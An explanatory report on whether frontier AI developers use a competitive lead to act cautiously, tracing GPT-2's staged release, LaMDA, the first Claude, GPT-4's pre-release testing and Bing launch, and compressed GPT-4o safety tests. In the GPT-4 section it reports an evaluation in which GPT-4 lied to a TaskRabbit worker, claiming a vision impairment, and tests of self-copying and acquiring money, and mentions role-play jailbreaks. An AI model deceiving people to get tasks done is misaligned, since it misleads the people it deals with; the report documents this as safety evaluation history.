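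Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a reservation like the one in Anthropic's earlier policies. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has warned that pressure to outpace rivals can lead to reckless decisions. In early 2025, he said of global cooperation, "it's going to require everybody to come together".

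### Asking for help to slow down

By summer 2026, many people inside the companies were saying that no company could easily slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier developers, appeared on July 28 with more than 1,200 signatures and later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The statement says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing it.

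The statement contains neither a commitment by any company to slow down nor a request that any do so. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. He told Nolan (2026), for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

The claim about pressure counts against the lead-preservation argument, since some of the people who make the claim decide how their companies use a lead. If they feel unable to slow down when they are a few months ahead, a lead of that size is not producing much caution. But the claim is convenient for them, because it moves responsibility to governments. It is also too general to settle the matter, because it does not distinguish a company that is level with its rivals from one that could pause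 for less time than its lead and lose sales but not first place.

Altman said around the same time that he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. On a podcast, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes both remarks. Altman did not say in either one what OpenAI would do on its own if it were ahead.

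The government's answer that autumn was to ask for oversight. On September 29, President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it: Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The name is misleading: "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

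1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against it hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

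None of these layers requires a company to delay a model because it is ahead, but they could make a decision to hurry more visible to the board and the auditor, who might then object. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

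### Which promises depend on competition

| Depends on | Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about competitors | Anthropic, 2023: no training or release without adequate safeguards | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Nothing about competitors | OpenAI, 2025: halt development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards | The adjustment clause also covers Critical models |
| Nothing about competitors | Six companies, 2026: internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No duty to delay |
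| Being in the lead | Anthropic, 2026: delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Only for highly capable models, and only while it believes its lead is significant |
| Competitors' conduct | OpenAI, 2018: stop competing and assist a safety-conscious project | OpenAI judges which project qualifies |
| Competitors' conduct | OpenAI, 2025: stay stricter than a careless rival when lowering its own safeguards | The required level can fall with the rival's |
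| Competitors' conduct | Anthropic, 2026: match careful rivals, and delay until it can | All close rivals must be safe |

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research also belongs with the promises that did not depend on competitors.

Anthropic's 2026 promise is the only one in the table that links caution to having a lead. Before it, a leading company could follow its own rules and still use its entire lead to move faster, as long as its models met the required safeguards.

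The 2025 and 2026 rules differ most when nobody knows how careful a rival is, which is probably the usual situation. OpenAI must then keep all its safeguards, because it has not confirmed that the rival's are weaker. Anthropic does not have to delay, because it lacks strong evidence that the rival is safe and may also lack clear evidence that it is ahead.

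## Models held back before ChatGPT: GPT-2, LaMDA and the first Claude

Before 2023, AI developers had few detailed rules about when to hold a model back. OpenAI had its Charter, and Google had a short set of AI Principles from 2018. Yet between 2019 and early 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back for months or years a language model that seemed better than anything the public could use.

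### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 set records on many language-modelling tests but was far behind the best systems at translation and summarization. Given a few attempts, the model could write a coherent page on a familiar subject, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water.

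Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether other labs would build and publish similar systems, or how soon, so it did not know how long its lead would last (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers could already reproduce its results, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

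OpenAI waited because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In February it promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May, according to MIT Technology Review, it adopted the plan to release larger and larger versions.

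| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report on social impacts and a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Updated report and a better detector |

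OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019, 264 days after announcing it. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* the same day.

OpenAI used some of this time to study the risks it had named, and it gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's news stories. In the first study, the researchers picked the most readable samples by hand, and people rated stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. The second study used an automatic process instead, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility.

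The full GPT-2 model scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility than the August version, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. The reasoning resembles the marginal-risk clause that OpenAI adopted in 2025, except that here OpenAI compared the model with one of its own earlier releases. A staged release makes this comparison easier to pass, because each version is compared with the one just before it. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version.

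A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on texts from four extremist ideologies and got models that could write propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector recognized the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time, but the company thought a detector in real use might need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. OpenAI also watched online forums and found people talking about misuse but no good evidence of anyone attempting it, though it admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

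OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan. Outsiders can't tell how bad a finding would have had to be to do so. The studies still count as caution, because they did little to make GPT-2 a better product and OpenAI published the unwelcome results along with the welcome ones.

OpenAI's GPT-2 partners were not fully independent because they needed its written approval before publishing, although OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release, so that auditors would not fear losing access after reporting unflattering findings.

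By August, meanwhile, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, went ahead and published theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said they had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

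The Brown graduate students argued that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to copy, and that large models are the best tools for detecting text from other large models. They released their copy of GPT-2 in August, soon after OpenAI began the third stage of its own release. They also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023.

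After August, anyone could get a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI still finished its release schedule because it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. Rivals did not force the final step, although OpenAI had considered others' progress in replicating the model when it released the May version.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had some influence on others. Hugging Face, which develops language software, and the Grover team also held back their larger models. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting. It had planned to give GPT-2 away, so it lost no sales, and its staff could keep working on larger models. In 2019, the researchers who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws, which showed how models improve with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. GPT-2 is good evidence that a leading developer will delay a release to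 study risks, but weak evidence that it will slow its research.

### LaMDA: caution that lasted until ChatGPT

Google's chatbot LaMDA began in about 2018 as Meena, a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. Noam Shazeer later joined him. Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes the pair's technology as more powerful than anything else available at the time. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", as Kelly reported for ITPro.

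Outsiders had little chance to check LaMDA for themselves. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. Google opened a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public 22 months later, in March 2023. De Freitas and Shazeer had been looking for ways to give users access to the technology since at least 2020.

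Google's leaders gave safety as a reason for not releasing the company's chatbot. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, said the team had asked for a limited release like GPT-2's, but the leadership refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. In November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to lead the way in letting people generate text and images in bulk without controls. Fortune (2023), which carried the interview, noted that OpenAI launched ChatGPT four weeks later.

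People familiar with the company also said Google feared losing money and reputation. It earned most of its revenue from search advertising, and a chatbot that gave false or offensive answers could damage trust in its search engine. Several public disputes had already made executives nervous. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company had fired her, which Google denied. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it when his claims caused controversy inside the company.

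Google's safety and business motives are hard to separate before ChatGPT because both favored waiting. An offensive chatbot would have been a safety problem and an embarrassment. Once ChatGPT became popular, waiting became the greater danger to Google's search business, but LaMDA still had the same faults. If safety had been the main obstacle, we would expect Google to have kept waiting until its reviewers were satisfied.

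Google did not do so. Its technology review council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, according to a report in the Deccan Herald, and in December its leadership declared a "code red". Google's public tone had not changed. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quoted senior vice president James Manyika that month on the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges". On February 6, 2023, Google announced a test of Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Fortune, 2023).

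The most detailed account of the change is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. It describes several changes to the way Google approved a launch:

- Leaders decided to call new products "experiments", expecting the public to forgive more of their faults.
- Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85 percent instead of 99. Child safety still required 100 percent.
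- Staff responsible for safety and ethics said their superiors had told them not to get in the way of the new AI tools.
- In March, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

Employees who tried Bard before the launch reported that when asked how to land a plane, it often gave advice that would lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In a February message seen by nearly 7,000 people, one employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

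Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone. She said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google promised to be "bold and responsible". But Google also said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. That reason for the timing was unrelated to its tests.

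It is less clear how Google used the years before. The company said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy, and its engineers tried the model in Google Assistant and in search. In 2021 it promised to double its AI ethics team. Yet employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were still almost entirely voluntary in 2023, and the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, in layoffs that January. One former employee who asked to work on fairness said managers routinely discouraged it, according to Insurance Journal. Google had far more time than OpenAI had with GPT-2, but there is much less public evidence that it used the time to prepare.

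Google's refusal to release the chatbot also helped drive out the two people who knew it best, De Freitas and Shazeer. Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise a public release. Google could keep its model secret, but the two researchers knew how to build another. They left in late 2021, founded Character.AI and had a chatbot on the market in 2022.

### The first Claude: a model kept for research

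Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022, when the company was about a year old. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023), the company said it had decided "to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The wait therefore lasted between nine months and a year.

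Anthropic did not say how large the gap had been, and it gave no test scores from 2022 that would let outsiders estimate it. Its comparison was also limited to public models. Google had LaMDA internally that same spring, and Anthropic could not test it. Claude may have been well ahead of anything customers could use but only slightly ahead of rivals' private models, or not ahead of them at all.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared what people would do with it, whereas Anthropic held back Claude because it worried about what other developers would do after seeing it. Anthropic wrote that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It therefore generally didn't publish its capabilities research, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. This argument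 for secrecy does not depend on staying ahead, because if a demonstration would make every developer hurry, hiding the model gives the whole field more time, including rivals.

Anthropic said it used the time for safety research, but it did not list which studies depended on Claude. It argued that some methods only work on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Such work is hard to classify. Anthropic presents Constitutional AI as safety research, but in the same document it also mentions the method's reduced need for human feedback as an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. Some of what Anthropic did with Claude in 2022 probably both reduced risk and improved the eventual product.

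ChatGPT came out more than halfway through Anthropic's wait to release Claude. Anthropic did not name it as the reason for the change, but ChatGPT did more than any other public launch that winter to narrow the gap Anthropic had described.

Some outsiders took the decision as a lasting policy under which Anthropic would build the best models it could for research but release only models no better than those already public. They accused the company of abandoning this policy when it later released models that led the field. *Core views on AI safety* contains no such promise. In it, Anthropic announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards, and this plan became the Responsible Scaling Policy six months later. Other critics objected to releasing Claude at all, arguing that even the delayed release may have added to the race between Anthropic and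 OpenAI.

Anthropic may have lost the early consumer market through its caution, since Claude existed before ChatGPT launched and might have been released first. But to win that market, Anthropic would have had to offer a free chatbot to the public, make it as well liked as ChatGPT, and, as a young company, find enough computers to serve its users. Anthropic also could not have known in spring 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so although it may have given up a great deal by waiting, it did not knowingly give up all of it. The case is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if it knew a fortune was at stake.

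### What a rival's launch does to an unreleased lead

A company can choose how long to hold back its best model, but whether the delay still makes a difference depends on what its competitors release. Google stopped holding back LaMDA within months of ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic's condition for releasing Claude was a smaller gap between it and the models on the market, which also depended on other companies. Only OpenAI, which had no sales to lose in 2019, kept to its release schedule for GPT-2 after others had caught up.

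By the measure in the worked example, a company that waits until a rival has released an equally good model gives up its entire release lead. That is a real sacrifice, and it supports part of the lead-preservation argument. Google had stricter approval standards when it had no popular competitor, and it lowered them within weeks of getting one. A longer lead might well have prolonged its caution.

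Google might have kept its lead longer if it had been more secretive. It had published much of the research that made ChatGPT possible, including the transformer, so its openness helped a competitor put pressure on it to release its own chatbot. But more time would have helped only if Google had used it to prepare. When the pressure came, Google's reviewers still thought the chatbot could cause harm, and they did not have the power to stop its release.

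## GPT-4: months of testing and an early launch in Bing

When ChatGPT pushed Google into releasing its chatbot, OpenAI was holding back a much stronger model. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it under that name until March 14, 2023. This is the best-documented case of a clear leader waiting, mostly because OpenAI described the model's risks and its own preparations at length in the *GPT-4 System Card*.

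| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers |
| Mid-November 2022 | OpenAI's executives order a chatbot within two weeks |
| November 30, 2022 | ChatGPT launches on an older model, GPT-3.5 |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft launches a preview of its new Bing, running on an early GPT-4 |
| March 10, 2023 | OpenAI runs internal attacks on the launch version of GPT-4 |
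| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

GPT-4 finished training in August, and OpenAI released it six and a half to seven and a half months later, depending on the exact day training ended. OpenAI says it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". In an earlier version of the system card, it said eight months.

OpenAI was still ahead when the testing ended. In its technical report, which left out the training methods, OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best published results on seven tests. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The best outside model scored 70.7 percent under similar conditions, and the best specially tuned model scored 75.2 percent. GPT-4 lost only one of the seven comparisons, to a system built for that test. These scores are for the model as it came out of pretraining, so OpenAI probably had most of this ability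 in August. OpenAI could not compare GPT-4 with models that rivals were keeping private.

### What the outside testers did

OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts, in fields from nuclear risk to education, try to make early versions of GPT-4 do harmful things, a practice called red teaming. Those who studied weapons of mass destruction found that GPT-4 sometimes saved hours of research compared with a search engine and was no less accurate. It could modify some harmful compounds already described online, but the testers could not get it to design new ones. Its longer answers were also more often wrong. In cybersecurity, it could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them.

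The Financial Times (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that makes 500 to 2,000 hours, or at most about one person's working year, which is little outside testing for a seven-month wait.

The length of the testing period may have mattered more than the number of hours spent testing. In 2025, a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. If so, testers who had only a few days or weeks, as some did for later models, could easily have missed them. But this is one anonymous person's account, and it does not specify the capabilities.

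The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested for a more speculative risk, that GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money without human help. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at the full task of copying itself and acquiring money on its own.

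But ARC never had the version that OpenAI released, and could not train the model further to see what it might learn to do. The released version could handle more text at once and solved some problems better, both relevant to the weaknesses ARC had found. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version before anyone could judge it reliably, but released it without that test. OpenAI's own staff ran test attacks on the launch version on March 10, four days before the release. They had tested several similar versions earlier, but four days would have left little time to fix any serious new problem.

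### Safety training and its effects

OpenAI also spent the months retraining GPT-4. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. For some requests, OpenAI added another reward for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. To assign it, a copy of GPT-4 used written rules to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or forbidden content.

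| Measure | GPT-4 at launch | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to requests for forbidden content | 82% less | GPT-3.5 |
| Following OpenAI's policy on sensitive requests, such as medical advice | 29% more often | GPT-3.5 |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | 0.73% of answers, down from 6.48% | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented facts about the world | 19 points higher | GPT-3.5 |
| Avoiding invented details about a supplied text | 29 points higher | GPT-3.5 |
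| Accuracy on a test of common falsehoods | about 60%, up from 30% | Earlier version |

These are large improvements, but all except the last compare GPT-4 with an older and weaker model, so they don't separate the effect of seven months of work from that of better pretraining. Users could also still get around the safeguards, for instance by asking the model to play a character that always did the opposite of what the model normally would. OpenAI called the safeguards "limited" and "brittle in some cases".

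Much of this work would have made sense for a company that cared only about sales. Customers want fewer invented facts and fewer pointless refusals, and in a blind comparison people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of prompts. The weapons tests and ARC's experiments are much clearer examples of caution, since hardly any customers would have noticed their absence.

### The forecasters' answer

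OpenAI also worried that the launch could push other developers to race, which would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this "acceleration risk" as one of its reasons for taking six months before the launch. It hired forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the launch would affect the risk. They predicted that the risk would fall if OpenAI waited another six months or announced GPT-4 more quietly than it had announced GPT-3.

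OpenAI did not wait another six months. This is unusually direct evidence about a leader's priorities, because the company had asked forecasters whether more delay would help and published their answer that it would. But the forecasters predicted the effect of a delay without weighing it against the benefits of a launch. OpenAI did not publish how large an effect they expected, and it called the method experimental. It also doubted that a quiet announcement would achieve much, because it had learned from recent launches that people notice a striking new ability anyway.

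### Why ChatGPT came first

OpenAI hurried the most important of those launches, ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full a February 2023 column about the launch by Kevin Roose of The New York Times. According to Roose's sources, GPT-4 was nearly ready in mid-November 2022 after months of testing, and OpenAI planned to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots. Then the executives changed their minds. Some worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought that a chatbot on an older model would bring in feedback to improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot and launched it as ChatGPT 13 days later.

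The feedback was useful, including for safety. OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false to train GPT-4 to make up less. But the fear of being upstaged is hard to reconcile with a comfortable lead. OpenAI had the strongest model documented from that autumn, and it hurried because of launches that Google and Anthropic, the two rivals with comparable chatbots, were not yet willing to make.

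OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to start a race. Greg Brockman, its president, predicted the night before the release that ChatGPT would produce no more than one popular thread on Twitter. More than a million people used it within five days, and engineers took computing power from other projects to keep it running. A shortage of computers or staff may therefore explain some of the remaining wait for GPT-4. Roose's account also suggests that a nearly finished GPT-4 was delayed for at most the last four months before its release, because OpenAI was still getting it ready until then.

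### GPT-4 inside Bing

The public could use GPT-4 through Microsoft's new Bing five weeks before the model's official release, without knowing it. On March 14, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, confirmed to GeekWire and other outlets that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 since its preview began. OpenAI therefore held GPT-4 back for about a sixth less time if the period ends at Bing's launch rather than at the official release.

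OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Some people at Microsoft were more worried that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, and Microsoft went ahead.

The Bing chatbot argued with users, and in a long exchange with Roose it gave its name as Sydney, declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappily married. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said in the company's defence that nobody could have discovered such things in the lab (Fortune, 2023). Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had made the same case to Axios: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center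 for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi's remark as an example of companies testing products on the public when they should have made them safe first. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, a simple precaution it could have taken before the launch.

Microsoft had already tested Sydney on people, which is another problem for Scott's defence. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* described complaints from users in India in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had learned from it.

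Whether GPT-4 was part of the Indian trial is still disputed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some colleagues believed it was. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, he said he had been told that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of the two companies that was supposed to review new models before release. He said the board learned of the trial from reports of Bing's odd behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the trial had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said a predecessor of the board had approved GPT-4 before Microsoft first released it in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the allegation little weight, noting that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the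 Times article and that Microsoft denied it.

The allegation became stronger in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the safety board evaluated it. According to AIChief, she did not think the model was a significant risk but wanted the companies to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in 2023. The jury later sided with the company, but Musk's case was about OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict does not establish which model Microsoft used.

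Two former employees' accounts, one given under oath, make an unapproved trial of GPT-4 fairly likely despite Microsoft's denial. Even if Microsoft is right about the model, users had complained about Sydney more than two months before Microsoft launched the chatbot much more widely with similar faults. OpenAI's wait to release GPT-4 also depended on Microsoft, which had access to the model and was in more of a hurry.

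### The rivals and the lead

Microsoft wanted a race with Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge on the day of Bing's launch, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had announced Bard the day before. Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Anthropic was reportedly raising $300 million. Meta and Musk's xAI released chatbots later that year. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition "a race to the bottom".

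It is less clear that the launches shortened OpenAI's lead. Google was in a hurry to launch Bard, but this does not show that it had caught up. OpenAI also gained, as ChatGPT had 30 million users within two months and Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion deal. Google first announced a model that it said could beat GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, about 16 months after GPT-4 finished training. If OpenAI could have released GPT-4 immediately after training, its seven-month wait used up about 44 percent (7/16) of its release lead.

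The true share is probably well below that. OpenAI could not have sold GPT-4 in August 2022 without much of the retraining it did afterwards, and an earlier release would have alerted Google sooner. If only the four months after mid-November count as delay, the share falls to 25 percent, and OpenAI may have spent some of that time keeping ChatGPT online. OpenAI has not reported slowing its research during the wait, so its research lead may have barely shrunk.

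OpenAI was cautious with GPT-4, but its caution applied to only that model. The forecasters had studied how GPT-4's launch might speed up the race. ChatGPT's launch did the most to start that race, and OpenAI had prepared it in under two weeks, using a model two years older than GPT-4.

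## Compressed safety testing in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's lead was shrinking after Google announced Gemini Ultra, as the company prepared its next major model, GPT-4o, for release in May 2024. GPT-4o was the first major opportunity to apply the original version of OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI ran the framework's tests in one week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen, according to a July 2024 Washington Post report. Employees complained about the schedule, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three unnamed sources.

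OpenAI did not dispute the length of the tests. A member of its preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week was enough to complete them but the timing had been "squeezed". Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

The team had prepared for the rush by doing practice runs in the weeks before and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was designed to keep the launch date even if a bad result changed which version the public got.

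The team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results. This matters more than the party invitation, which is probably the least important detail, since employees expected GPT-4o to pass and companies often plan celebrations early. Many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety process as an afterthought the first time it mattered. The team member said the staff's conclusion was "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

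### The promise of 20 percent

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a few days after the GPT-4o launch. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

OODA Loop quoted Leike as writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

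Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never got anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said that managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. One source said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent, which left at least three readings:

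- 20 percent in each of the four years
- 5 percent a year, adding up to 20 percent
- 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, then most of it in the fourth

OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would soon be a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, for example, the promised amount would equal less than 7 percent of the total after one year and less than 1 percent after three.

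Two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker that it had received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes these passages and an account in which Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for work that made money.

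These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it could have provided 1 or 2 percent a year while planning to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. But that is hard to believe given that Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic. She would have had no reason to say so if she had expected OpenAI to deliver the rest later.

In a letter to US senators in summer 2024, OpenAI said it had promised at least 20 percent of its computing power to AI safety over several years, had always meant this for safety efforts across the company, and was still keeping the promise. The original announcement partly supports this interpretation. It called the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute. However, the announcement dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, while the letter referred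 to AI safety in general. That could include teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would need to do anyway to sell it. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI's letter did not give the amount provided so far.

By August 2024, OpenAI had also lost nearly half of the staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI over several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). This is an unofficial estimate, and Kokotajlo had himself left in protest.

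Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike in their reply and described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. They promised "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Their position is reasonable, and many safety researchers also prefer experiments to theory. But it made testing before release more important, and OpenAI had just fitted those tests for GPT-4o into a week.

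### Days to test o3

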